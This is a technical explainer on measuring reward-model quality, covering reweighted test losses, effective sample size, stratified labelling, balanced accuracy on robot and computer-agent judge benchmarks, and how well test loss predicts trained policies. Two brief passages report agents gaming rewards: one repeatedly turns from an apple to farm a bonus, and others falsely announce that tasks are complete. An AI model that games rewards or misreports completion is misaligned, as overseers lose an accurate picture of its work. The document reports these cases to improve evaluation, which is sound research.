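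Reweighting still makes the comparison between the models clearer, because the gap between them grows by a larger factor than the standard error. If the two losses were independent, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt 2$ times that of either one. Model A's naive advantage of 0.0054 is only 1.2 of these standard errors, which could easily be luck. Model B's advantage of 0.107 under equal weights is 3.3 standard errors.

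### Effective sample size

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a quick measure of what unequal weights cost. If example $i$ has weight $a_i$ and the weights add up to one, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i a_i^2$. Each of the $n_g$ frames in a group has weight $w_g/n_g$, so the group adds $w_g^2/n_g$ to the sum. With equal group weights,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{1}{920} + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{30}\right)} \approx 165.$$

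After reweighting, the 1,000 frames give about as much precision as 165 frames divided equally among the three situations. The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and drops towards 1 when one weight dominates (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, a 2025 textbook).

Reweighting the test set to match the policy's answers can quickly reduce the effective sample size. In the earlier example, training raises the share of overrated answers from 1% to about 7% with a strong penalty for drifting, or to 60% with a weaker one. If 10 of 1,000 test answers are overrated, the effective sample size is about 740 with the strong penalty and 28 with the weaker one.

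Kish's formula uses only the weights, so a developer can apply it before anyone has labelled a frame. But it ignores how much the losses vary, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that this may introduce a substantial error. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that the formula's derivation needs so many assumptions that it is hard to defend even as an approximation. In the arena, the formula overstates the effective sample size because the rare groups also have the most variable losses. With the standard deviations above, 38 frames from each group, or 114 in all, would give the same standard error as the 1,000.

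### Comparing two models on the same frames

Both reward models score the same frames, and a frame that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In a paired comparison, the developer therefore subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each frame and applies the variance formula to the differences. If the two models' losses have the same standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$, the differences have standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho = 0.8$, that is $0.63s$, compared with $1.41s$ for independent losses.

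Pairing would then cut the standard error from 0.033 to 0.015 for the reweighted difference and from 0.0044 to 0.0019 for the naive difference. A's small naive advantage would be 2.8 standard errors. Both differences would then probably be real, with A better on the average frame and B better when the three situations count equally.

Language-model tests show similar gains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a comparison between two models at 1 to 2 points if the researcher pairs their results on each problem and averages over repeated answers. A reward model that outputs a single number gives the same answer the same score every time, so only the pairing would help.

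### Neighbouring frames are not independent

The variance formula assumes independent examples, but frames from one clip show nearly the same thing. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, describes the same problem in stock prices, where one event can produce up to 20 positive rows, and therefore reports results by event as well as by row. Ignoring this dependence can make standard errors much too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same question.

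If each clip supplies $m$ frames and the losses on any two of them have correlation $r$, the variance rises by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. With five frames per clip and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 4.2, and the standard error of the reweighted loss rises from 0.023 to 0.047. B's advantage of 0.107 would then fall to 1.6 standard errors without pairing, or 3.6 with pairing if the differences have the same within-clip correlation as the losses. Extra frames from the same clip add very little precision. At this correlation, 50 labelled frames from one clip give about as much precision as 1.2 independent frames.

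The developer can estimate the standard error of the difference without knowing the correlation. The developer draws as many clips as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, then recomputes both models' reweighted losses on the drawn clips and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recorded differences is the estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with test questions, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases, and describes this as the standard remedy for clustered data.

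The method fails when a situation appears in only one or two clips. If 2 of 100 test clips show an apple being eaten, about 13% of the resamples will contain neither. Resampling the two separately from the rest prevents that, but there are only three possible results (the first clip twice, the second twice, or one of each), and the variance estimated from them is, on average, half the true variance.

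### Label more rare cases

The remedy for an imprecise group loss is more examples from that group. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, calculate what one more label is worth. Applied to chosen weights, their result is that a further example in group $g$ lowers the variance by

$$\frac{w_g^2 s_g^2}{n_g} - \frac{w_g^2 s_g^2}{n_g+1} = \frac{w_g^2 s_g^2}{n_g(n_g+1)}.$$

In the arena, adding one more frame near an apple would lower the variance by 2%, about 33,000 times as much as adding one more empty frame would.

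A developer planning the test set from scratch can use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $w_g s_g$. With equal weights, the three groups should therefore share the labels in the ratio 0.05 to 0.3 to 0.3:

| Division of 1,000 labels (neither, hazard, apple) | Standard error with equal weights | Standard error with natural shares |
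|---|---|---|
| Natural: 920, 50, 30 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Equal: 333, 333, 333 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Neyman: 77, 462, 462 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The developer would need about 11,400 labels to reach the same precision with equal weights and the natural mix of frames. As the last column shows, the Neyman division measures the naive loss less precisely than the natural mix does, because it includes so few empty frames. The developer therefore has to choose the weights before dividing up the labels.

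Singh derives a similar result for two classes. If the loss gives both classes equal total weight and varies equally within each, the best plan is to label the same number of examples from each. Compared with sampling in natural proportions, this divides the variance by $1/(4\pi(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the rare class's share. That is about 9 for a share of 3% and 25 for a share of 1%.

When label costs differ between groups, Morikawa and colleagues' version of the rule makes $n_g$ proportional to $w_g s_g/\sqrt{c_g}$, where $c_g$ is the cost of one label. A group whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many labels as it otherwise would.

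The rule also needs $s_g$, which is unknown before labelling, and estimating it from a small pilot sample is risky. If the first two apple frames happen to have similar losses, the estimate of $s_g$ is close to zero and a developer following the rule stops labelling apple frames. In Morikawa and colleagues' experiments, methods that relied on such estimates could do more than ten times worse when the pilot was small. Their own method adds labels one at a time and allows for the uncertainty in each $s_g$. On a dataset of online comments, its mean squared error was roughly 7% to 14% lower than with an equal division. An equal division needs no pilot, so it is a reasonable default for a developer who wants equal weights.

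All of these plans require the developer to know a frame's group before having it labelled, so groups can be based on metadata but not on the human rating. The developer also needs a large supply of unlabelled video. If 3% of frames are near an apple, finding 462 of them means sorting through about 15,400 frames.

Reweighting can't help a group with no examples, because there is no $L_g$ to weight. A model can also look better than it is on a group with only a few examples. If the model makes a serious error on one apple frame in 20, there is a 21% chance that 30 independent frames will include none of those errors. Both the group loss and its estimated standard error will then be too low.

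### Why unequal sampling needn't bias the result

If $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing example $i$ from a pool of $N$, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator described earlier is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{chosen}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If the developer repeated the sampling many times, example $i$ would appear in a fraction $\pi_i$ of the samples and contribute $\ell_i/\pi_i$ each time, so its average contribution would be $\ell_i$. The estimate's expected value is therefore the pool's average loss, however unequal the probabilities are, as long as they are known and none is zero.

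To use chosen weights, the developer multiplies each term by $w_g/p_g$. If the developer samples $n_g$ of the $N_g$ pool examples in a group at random, then $\pi_i = n_g/N_g$ and $p_g = N_g/N$. The pool sizes cancel, so each group contributes $w_g$ times the average loss on its sampled examples, and these contributions add up to the reweighted test loss. A developer with fixed weights therefore doesn't need to know how common each situation is in the pool.

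The estimate is most precise when $\ell_i/\pi_i$ varies little, which means choosing examples with high losses more often. The losses are unknown before labelling, so the developer has to predict them.

### Two studies of sampling

Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 34 image-classification tasks. They used either the classifier's own confidence or a larger model's to predict the probability that the classifier was right about each unlabelled image. They sorted the images into ten groups by this prediction, sampled from each group, and compared the error of the resulting accuracy estimate with the error from a purely random sample.

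They report gains of up to about tenfold. In their detailed results, the largest reduction in mean squared error is ninefold, on MNIST's handwritten digits. They also describe CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as a tenfold case, but its largest reduction is fivefold. There was no gain on DMLab Frames, a set of images from a three-dimensional game world, because the predictions barely separated the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong.

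Sampling each group in proportion to its size never raised the mean squared error more than 5% above that of random sampling. Neyman allocation produced the largest reductions in error but also the largest increases. When it relied on a larger model's uncorrected confidence, its error on DMLab Frames was 55% higher than with random sampling. On Pascal VOC 2007, it assigned too few labels to images that the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, although its results there varied considerably. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional sampling by default and Neyman allocation only when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

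Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratified sampling with importance sampling. Their design divides the pool into groups and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, it picks examples more often if the classifier seems likely to get them wrong, then weights the results to compensate. They compared this design with each method alone; importance sampling alone favours likely errors across the whole pool. Efficiency is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design, so an efficiency of 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels to be as precise.

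| Dataset | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private company data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Digits | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The large gains on MNIST and the company data come from classifiers that are wrong less than 1% of the time. A random sample of 100 MNIST images has a 37% chance of containing no errors, so sampling where errors are likely helps a great deal.

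On Digits, another set of handwritten numerals, plain importance sampling did better than the combined design. Judging by the paper's variance formulas, this may be because plain importance sampling can move labels towards the groups with the most errors, whereas the combined design fixes each group's share of labels by its size. With other settings, plain importance sampling still did better on Digits, but the gains were much smaller, with efficiencies of 1.65 for plain importance sampling and 1.13 for the combined design.

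The credit-default result is weaker than it looks in the table. In the full results, the combined design's efficiency was 0.93 with 300 labels, 1.42 with 500 and 0.87 with 600. In theory, it should hardly depend on the number of labels, so these differences are probably noise around a gain of about 10%.

Both studies estimate a classifier's natural error rate, so they offer evidence about how to choose examples for labelling, but not about which weights a developer should want. The sampling methods should also work for reward models, since the Horvitz–Thompson estimator works for any loss. Fogliato and colleagues repeated their tests with squared error, the usual loss for ratings, and found a similar pattern.

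Predicting the losses is harder for a reward model, which often outputs a score without any measure of confidence. A developer could use the disagreement among several reward models instead, but the models may all make the same mistake. For example, other models trained on similar videos might well share Robometer's error on wrong-drawer runs. Sampling extra cases with high predicted rewards, as in the apple-collection study, would therefore also help.

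## How much do reported scores change when classes are balanced?

Balancing the classes lowers one robot model's published accuracy from 0.806 to 0.533, little better than chance, and leaves some other models' scores almost unchanged. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model judged whether the robot completed its task. A robot can be trained directly on these judgments, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

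One of the 13 models is RoboFAC-7B, which Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, trained on videos of simulated robots. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same project's real-robot recordings, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but only 2 of the 30 successes. A model's recall on a class is the share of that class's true members that it identifies, so the recalls here are 1 and 0.067. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

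$$\frac{1 + 2/30}{2} = 0.533.$$

RoboFAC-7B's original test set had 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same two recalls, plain accuracy on that mix would be

$$\frac{960}{1204} \times \frac{30}{30} + \frac{244}{1204} \times \frac{2}{30} = 0.811,$$

which is close to the published 0.806. Answering "failure" every time would score 960/1204 = 0.797.

With only thirty successes, the second recall could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Plain accuracy would stay between 0.80 and 0.84 across that range, so its match with the published score is a weak check. Results on other data are more convincing. RoboFAC-7B had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.55 on each of the 13 sources with both classes, and was right every time on the one source with only failures. The training data may be the cause, because Ye and colleagues simulated 8,960 failures and only 1,160 successes.

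A model that always answers "failure" would have an accuracy of 0.94 on PhAIL, one of the 14 sources, because 94% of the available attempts there are failures. On RH20T, another source, its accuracy would be 0.07 because 93% of the labelled attempts are successes. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 on both.

### What determines the size of the change

Let $\pi$ be the share of failures in a test set, $F$ the recall on failures and $S$ the recall on successes. Plain accuracy is $\pi F + (1-\pi)S$ and balanced accuracy is $(F+S)/2$, so

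$$\text{accuracy} - \text{balanced accuracy} = \left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(F - S).$$

Balancing the classes changes a score substantially only if they are far from equal in size and the model is much more accurate on one of them. RoboFAC-7B meets both conditions, and its score changes by about 0.28 (0.297 × 0.933). Guardian, another failure detector, has published scores of 0.77 and 0.85 on two test sets with almost equal numbers of failures and successes. Navasardyan and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 0.74 and 0.85 on attempts from those sets.

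Without recall for each class, a reader often can't tell how much balancing the classes would change a score. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested failure detection on 500 recordings, 445 of which show failures. Always answering "failure" gives an accuracy of 0.890, and nine of the 16 existing models they tested did worse. Another of the 16, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an accuracy of 0.900, which means it made 50 mistakes. That accuracy is consistent with a balanced accuracy of 0.545, if all 50 mistakes were on successes, or 0.944, if they were all on failures.

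When accuracy is very high, balancing the classes can lower the score less. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on their own data to produce ViFailback-8B, which had an accuracy of 0.982 on its original test set. It made nine mistakes, so its balanced accuracy was at least 0.918 even if all nine were on successes. The model could therefore tell failures from successes on those recordings. But on FailBench, which contains none of those recordings, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.587, compared with 0.675 for the original Qwen3-VL-8B, and it answered "failure" almost regardless of the video. Balancing the original test set would not have revealed this problem, because it appeared only on other robots and tasks.

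### Judges of computer-use agents

The original test sets for RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B contain far more failures than successes. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 general-purpose models judge 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on computers and phones. This set was more evenly balanced, with 43% of the attempts successful. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

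Balancing the classes changes scores little on this set. The largest change is 3.6 points, for Qwen3-VL-30B, which rises from 69.4% accuracy to 73.0% balanced accuracy. Balancing also moves Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 into first place, but the two are only 0.2 points apart on either measure.

The changes are much larger on a subset of 284 difficult attempts, 70% of which failed. Many of these failures look like successes because the agent ends by announcing that it has finished the task. Five examples, including a judge that always answers "failure", show the range:

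| Judge | Recall on successes | Recall on failures | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 77.3% | 63.0% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 45.5% | 59.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.8% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Always "failure" | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 50.0% |

The best judge is no more accurate than always giving the same answer, but its balanced accuracy is almost 20 points higher. GPT-5.2 scores 4 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on accuracy because it rejects most attempts and most attempts failed. On balanced accuracy, it scores 14 points lower.

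Balancing also helps show how much of the drop in scores on the difficult subset comes from harder cases and how much from a larger share of failures. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points, depending on the judge, and balanced accuracy fell by 19 to 34. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 20 points on both measures, so the cases were harder for it. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy fell by 38 points but its balanced accuracy fell by only 23. The other 15 points come from the larger share of failures, which that judge nearly always accepts.

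Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes. For a reward model, accepting a failure is usually the more serious error, because it rewards the agent for failing. A developer who cares more about one error can weight the two recalls unequally.

### Precision and F1 still depend on the mix

Many papers use other measures for rare classes. Precision is the share of a model's calls for a class that are correct. If a detector reports 58 failures and 30 are real, its precision on failures is 30/58 = 0.52. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number that is low if either of them is low:

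$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. It gives each class equal weight, so it can look like another version of balanced accuracy. But precision mixes the classes, because its denominator includes false alarms from the other class. For failures,

$$P = \frac{\pi F}{\pi F + (1-\pi)(1-S)}.$$

If failures become more common while $F$ and $S$ stay the same, precision rises, and F1 rises with it. RoboFAC-7B's two recalls give these scores on the two mixes:

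| Measure | 30 failures, 30 successes | 960 failures, 244 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| Precision on failures | 0.517 | 0.808 |
| F1 on failures | 0.682 | 0.894 |
| F1 on successes | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.403 | 0.509 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.533 | 0.533 |

This model labels nearly everything a failure, yet its F1 of 0.894 would look like strong failure detection. Its F1 on successes stays the same when the classes are balanced only because it never mistook a failure for a success. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the class proportions, whatever the recall on each class, as long as the examples within each class stay as difficult as before.

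Developers sometimes need a score that depends on the mix of successes and failures. Claude Opus 4.8 has a balanced accuracy of 90% on the full OSReward set, with recalls of 91.1% on successes and 88.9% on failures. At those rates, if it judged 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, it would accept about 46 of the 50 successes and about 105 of the 950 failures, so only 30% of the attempts it rewarded would be real successes. If the agent succeeded half the time, that figure would be 89%. Balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a developer who wants to know how many rewards will be wrong also has to estimate the agent's success rate.

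### Progress and setbacks

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* benchmarks models that score a robot's progress as it works, using 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. For each one-second step in which the true state of the task changed, the test checks whether the model's score moved in the right direction. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 such steps (9.8%) are setbacks.

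One model, ProcVLM-2B, has an F1 of 0.682 on advances and 0.201 on setbacks, mostly because advances are nine times as common. Its recalls are much closer, at 54.0% for advances and 46.5% for setbacks, but its precision is 0.924 for advances and 0.128 for setbacks. The model lowers its score on about 34% of the steps in which the robot advances, and there are so many of these steps that the false alarms far outnumber the real setbacks. If advances and setbacks were equally common and the model's error rates stayed the same, the two F1 scores would be about 0.55 and 0.51.

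The low F1 on setbacks is therefore weak evidence that ProcVLM-2B handles setbacks much worse than advances. It reports a setback only somewhat more often when there is one (47%) than when there isn't (34%), so it isn't good at either. The low precision would still matter to anyone using its setback reports to stop a robot, because about seven in eight of those reports in these videos were false.

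The mix can also separate models that balanced accuracy would rank as equal:

| Model | Recall on advances | Recall on setbacks | Mean recall | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-Cut | 91.6% | 26.8% | 59.2% | 0.596 | 85.3% |
| RynnValue-4B | 67.7% | 50.7% | 59.2% | 0.509 | 66.0% |

VLAC-Cut scores higher than RynnValue-4B on accuracy and macro-F1 because it predicts advances more often and most steps are advances, but RynnValue-4B detects almost twice as many setbacks. A model that always predicted an advance would have a macro-F1 of 0.474, higher than nine of the 18 specialised models tested on a single camera view.

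Giving setbacks half the weight still leaves some kinds of setback with very little. According to the benchmark's labels, about half of setbacks end a failed attempt, and another 41% follow a drop or a failure to release an object. Only 54 follow the placement of an object at a wrong destination. These are 0.3% of all steps, and balancing advances against setbacks raises their weight to just 1.6%, so a model that missed all 54 would lose only 1.6 points of balanced accuracy. General-purpose models recognised between 4% and 35% of them when comparing two images at a time, and at most 6% when scoring the whole sequence. To make such errors visible in the score, a developer has to give wrong destinations their own group.

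### Task categories and datasets

With more than two groups, the change in a score $s$ from natural shares $p_g$ to chosen weights $w_g$ is

$$\sum_g (w_g - p_g)\, s_g.$$

RewardBench 2 gives its six unequally sized categories equal weight. Compared with an average over prompts, this raises the weight of Ties by 11.2 percentage points, instruction following by 8.1 and mathematics by 6.9, and lowers the weight of Focus by 9.9, factuality by 8.8 and safety by 7.5. A reward model that scores 80% in five categories but 40% in instruction following would get 73.3% with equal weights and 76.6% with an average over prompts. If one model led another by 5 points in Focus, trailed it by 5 in Ties and matched it elsewhere, the two would get the same score with equal weights, but the first would lead by about one point with an average over prompts.

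Equal section weights made less difference in the earlier example from the older RewardBench. They lowered that model's score by 1.1 points, because they moved only about 9 percentage points of the total weight.

The same choice changes which model ranks first on FailBench. Gemini 3 Flash leads Gemma-4-31B by 0.77 to 0.75 when each source with both classes counts equally. When Navasardyan and colleagues pool all the attempts and compute one balanced accuracy, Gemma leads by 0.76 to 0.74. The pooled figure also includes the source with only failures, on which Gemma did much better, but those 30 attempts account for about 0.4 points of the reversal.

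All of these scores count right and wrong answers. *RoboReward* instead reports a loss, the average absolute difference between a model's progress score for a robot's attempt and a human-checked label, both on a scale from 1 to 5. One source, RoboArena, supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes, or 35%, but the published average gives every source equal weight, which the published figures imply is only about 4.5% for RoboArena.

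The effect of restoring RoboArena's natural share can be calculated from the same figures. In the last column, RoboArena has 35% of the weight and the other sources share the rest equally:

| Model | Loss on RoboArena | Loss on other sources | Published average | RoboArena at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.768 | 0.660 | 0.665 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.862 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.746 |
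| GPT-5 | 1.028 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.881 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.234 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.847 | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.877 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.913 |

The top two models keep their places, but RoboReward 4B overtakes GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro's loss rises by 15%, and it drops from fifth of these seven models to last. The losses of RoboReward 4B and Qwen3-VL 8B fall slightly. The last column is not a full average over episodes, because the other sources also differ in size.

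Testing on RoboArena alone would have hidden how much worse the 4B model performed overall when the researchers trained it without the failures they had constructed from successful recordings. Its loss on RoboArena was 0.797, slightly better than the fully trained version's 0.806, but its average loss over all sources was 1.450, compared with 0.845 for the fully trained version. RoboArena already contains many natural failures, so the model had learned to recognise failures there but not on other robots.

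The groups in this comparison are datasets from different robots and laboratories. Each dataset can contain both easy and dangerous moments, so the figures don't show how much the loss would change if, for example, frames near a hazard counted as much as empty frames.

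## Does a balanced test loss predict how the trained agent behaves?

Test loss correlated "relatively poorly with agent performance" in the apple-collection study, even though Rahtz and colleagues split their test set so that every situation appeared in it. They don't report a correlation coefficient, but they give two reasons for the result.

One factor is coverage, the extent to which the test data contain the states the agent will reach. The labelled clips showed either random actions or actions optimised for extreme predicted reward. An agent that walks from one apple to the next may encounter quite different states.

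The other is inconsistent feedback. The agent was unusually sensitive to it because the bonus for eating an apple depended on the predicted reward reaching 0.7 and then dropping. If the right value for a frame is 0.75, predictions of 0.65 and 0.85 have the same squared error, 0.01, but only 0.85 can trigger the bonus. The bonus was worth 100, whereas ordinary rewards could add up to at most about 63 over a 100-step plan, after the study's discount of 1% per step. The agent's choices therefore depended heavily on whether a prediction reached 0.7, which squared error doesn't measure.

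Some failures could have happened even with a test loss of zero. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, then looked back and repeated this, collecting the bonus each time. Contractors had to draw 0 whenever no apple was in view, so a perfect reward model's output would also have dropped to 0 when the agent turned away, and the agent would still have received the bonus.

Rahtz and colleagues briefly tried to build a better test set by hand. They steered the agent through the simulator from a distant starting point straight to an apple, and carefully sketched the rewards themselves. They thought this would probably have been the most principled solution with more time, but they gave up because they would have had to repeat the work for all six arenas. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena and seeing which did best. They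 could do this because the arena was computer-generated, but with a physical robot, accidents would happen during the selection.

### Choosing a reward model for a robot arm

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, had already looked for a way to choose that used fewer resources. Their simulated robot arm learned four tasks, such as putting an object into a box, from about 8,000 recorded attempts at each. The reward model labelled each time step as a success or a failure. A recording ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, or after 400 steps if it never did, so success steps were rare.

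Konyushkova and colleagues found in early trials that neither accuracy nor recall worked for selecting reward models, which they attribute to this imbalance. They instead used 59 to 101 annotated recordings per task to calculate precision, the F-score and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds for calling a step a success. All three correlated with the return, the total reward that the trained policy earned, but not closely enough to identify the best reward model in advance. Very high scores reliably went with good policies, but low scores were less informative because some low-scoring reward models still trained useful policies on the insertion task. The study doesn't report balanced accuracy, so we can't tell whether balancing the classes would have made accuracy a useful metric.

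The choice of training algorithm could matter more than any of these scores. With one learned reward, CRR did nearly as well as with the true reward. D4PG failed completely with the same learned reward, although it scored reasonably on two of the four tasks with the true one. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because it mostly imitates recorded actions and uses the rewards only to decide which to imitate more strongly. Since both algorithms used the same reward model, no test loss could have predicted both results.

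### Accuracy and regret

Studies of language models usually test whether accuracy, rather than loss, predicts the outcome of training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the "true" reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings.

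They wanted to predict regret, the true reward that a policy misses out on because developers optimised it for an imperfect reward model. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the imperfect model, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. Wen and colleagues measure the fraction of the possible gain that $\pi$ achieves:

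$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If $\pi_0$, $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ score 2, 3.5 and 4 respectively, the fraction is 0.75, and a quarter of the gain is lost.

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the fraction of the gain was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers and adjusts the policy in limited steps. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could differ considerably.

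Picking the most accurate reward model was better than guessing but unreliable. Wen and colleagues averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the policy it produced, which is 1 if that policy is always the best and 0.5 if it is always second. The average was 0.633 for best-of-n and 0.517 for PPO, while a random choice among nine would give about 0.31. These figures may be optimistic, because flipping labels produces fairly random errors but real reward models also make systematic ones, such as overrating apologies.

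Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy and regret separately in five categories of prompt. The table shows how well accuracy in a category predicted results in that same category, and which category's accuracy was the best predictor:

| Results in | Best-of-n: same category | Best-of-n: best predictor | PPO: same category | PPO: best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | Difficult chat, 0.68 | 0.35 | Safety, 0.61 |
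| Difficult chat | 0.68 | Difficult chat, 0.68 | 0.48 | Safety, 0.58 |
| Code | 0.72 | Code, 0.72 | 0.53 | Code, 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | Mathematics, 0.61 | 0.15 | Safety, 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.69 | Difficult chat, 0.71 | 0.53 | Safety, 0.53 |

Under best-of-n, accuracy in the same category was the best predictor in three of the five rows and almost the best in a fourth. Under PPO, it was the best in only two, and it predicted very little for mathematics. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, but PPO updates one network on all of them, so Wen and colleagues suggest that the categories influence each other during training. A developer who weights categories by expected use therefore has more reason to trust the result if the reward model will only pick among finished answers.

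If errors in one category can affect the others, a reward model's weakest categories may matter more than their shares suggest. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found evidence for this when they trained language models with different reward models and had people vote on the results. Scores taken from the low end of a reward model's accuracies across categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. This supports reporting the worst-group loss alongside any average, although the study compared only a few reward models.

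The quality of the answers in each test pair mattered too. Wen and colleagues found that the most predictive test sets for best-of-n paired middling answers with worse ones, while the most predictive sets for PPO, which pushes the policy further towards high scores, paired very good answers with middling ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that errors among the highest-scoring answers are the most harmful, and it suggests grouping pairs by answer quality as well as by subject.

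### Why equal accuracy can produce different policies

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, which make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. In a simplified setting where each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and a higher number makes the answer more probable, training changes that number at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

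where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $V$ the policy's average score. Ranking accuracy ignores how far $r(y)$ is from $V$ and how likely the policy is to write $y$.

Razin and colleagues focus on how far each score $r(y)$ is from $V$. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, every $r(y) - V$ is close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold.

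They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and six reward models, using a strong public reward model to stand in for human judgement. Five were trained in the usual way. They made the sixth by shrinking the gaps between the public model's scores while preserving their order, so its accuracy was 100%. The variance of its rewards was only 0.111, compared with 0.630 for a reward model that ranked just 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones.

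After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the specially constructed model was included. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94, so accuracy still added information. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because an imperfect reward model leads to over-optimisation.

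In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

A pairwise test loss would capture some of what accuracy misses, because it depends on the gap between the scores. But multiplying every score by ten also changes the loss, even though developers often rescale rewards before training, which cancels the multiplication. The loss is informative about variance only if the test answers resemble the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another, so even a good estimate applies only to the policy it was made for.

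### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to sort errors by their effect on training. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is tiny. An answer that scores below the average generally doesn't become more likely, so how far below it scores usually doesn't matter. The exception is an excellent answer that the reward model underrates.

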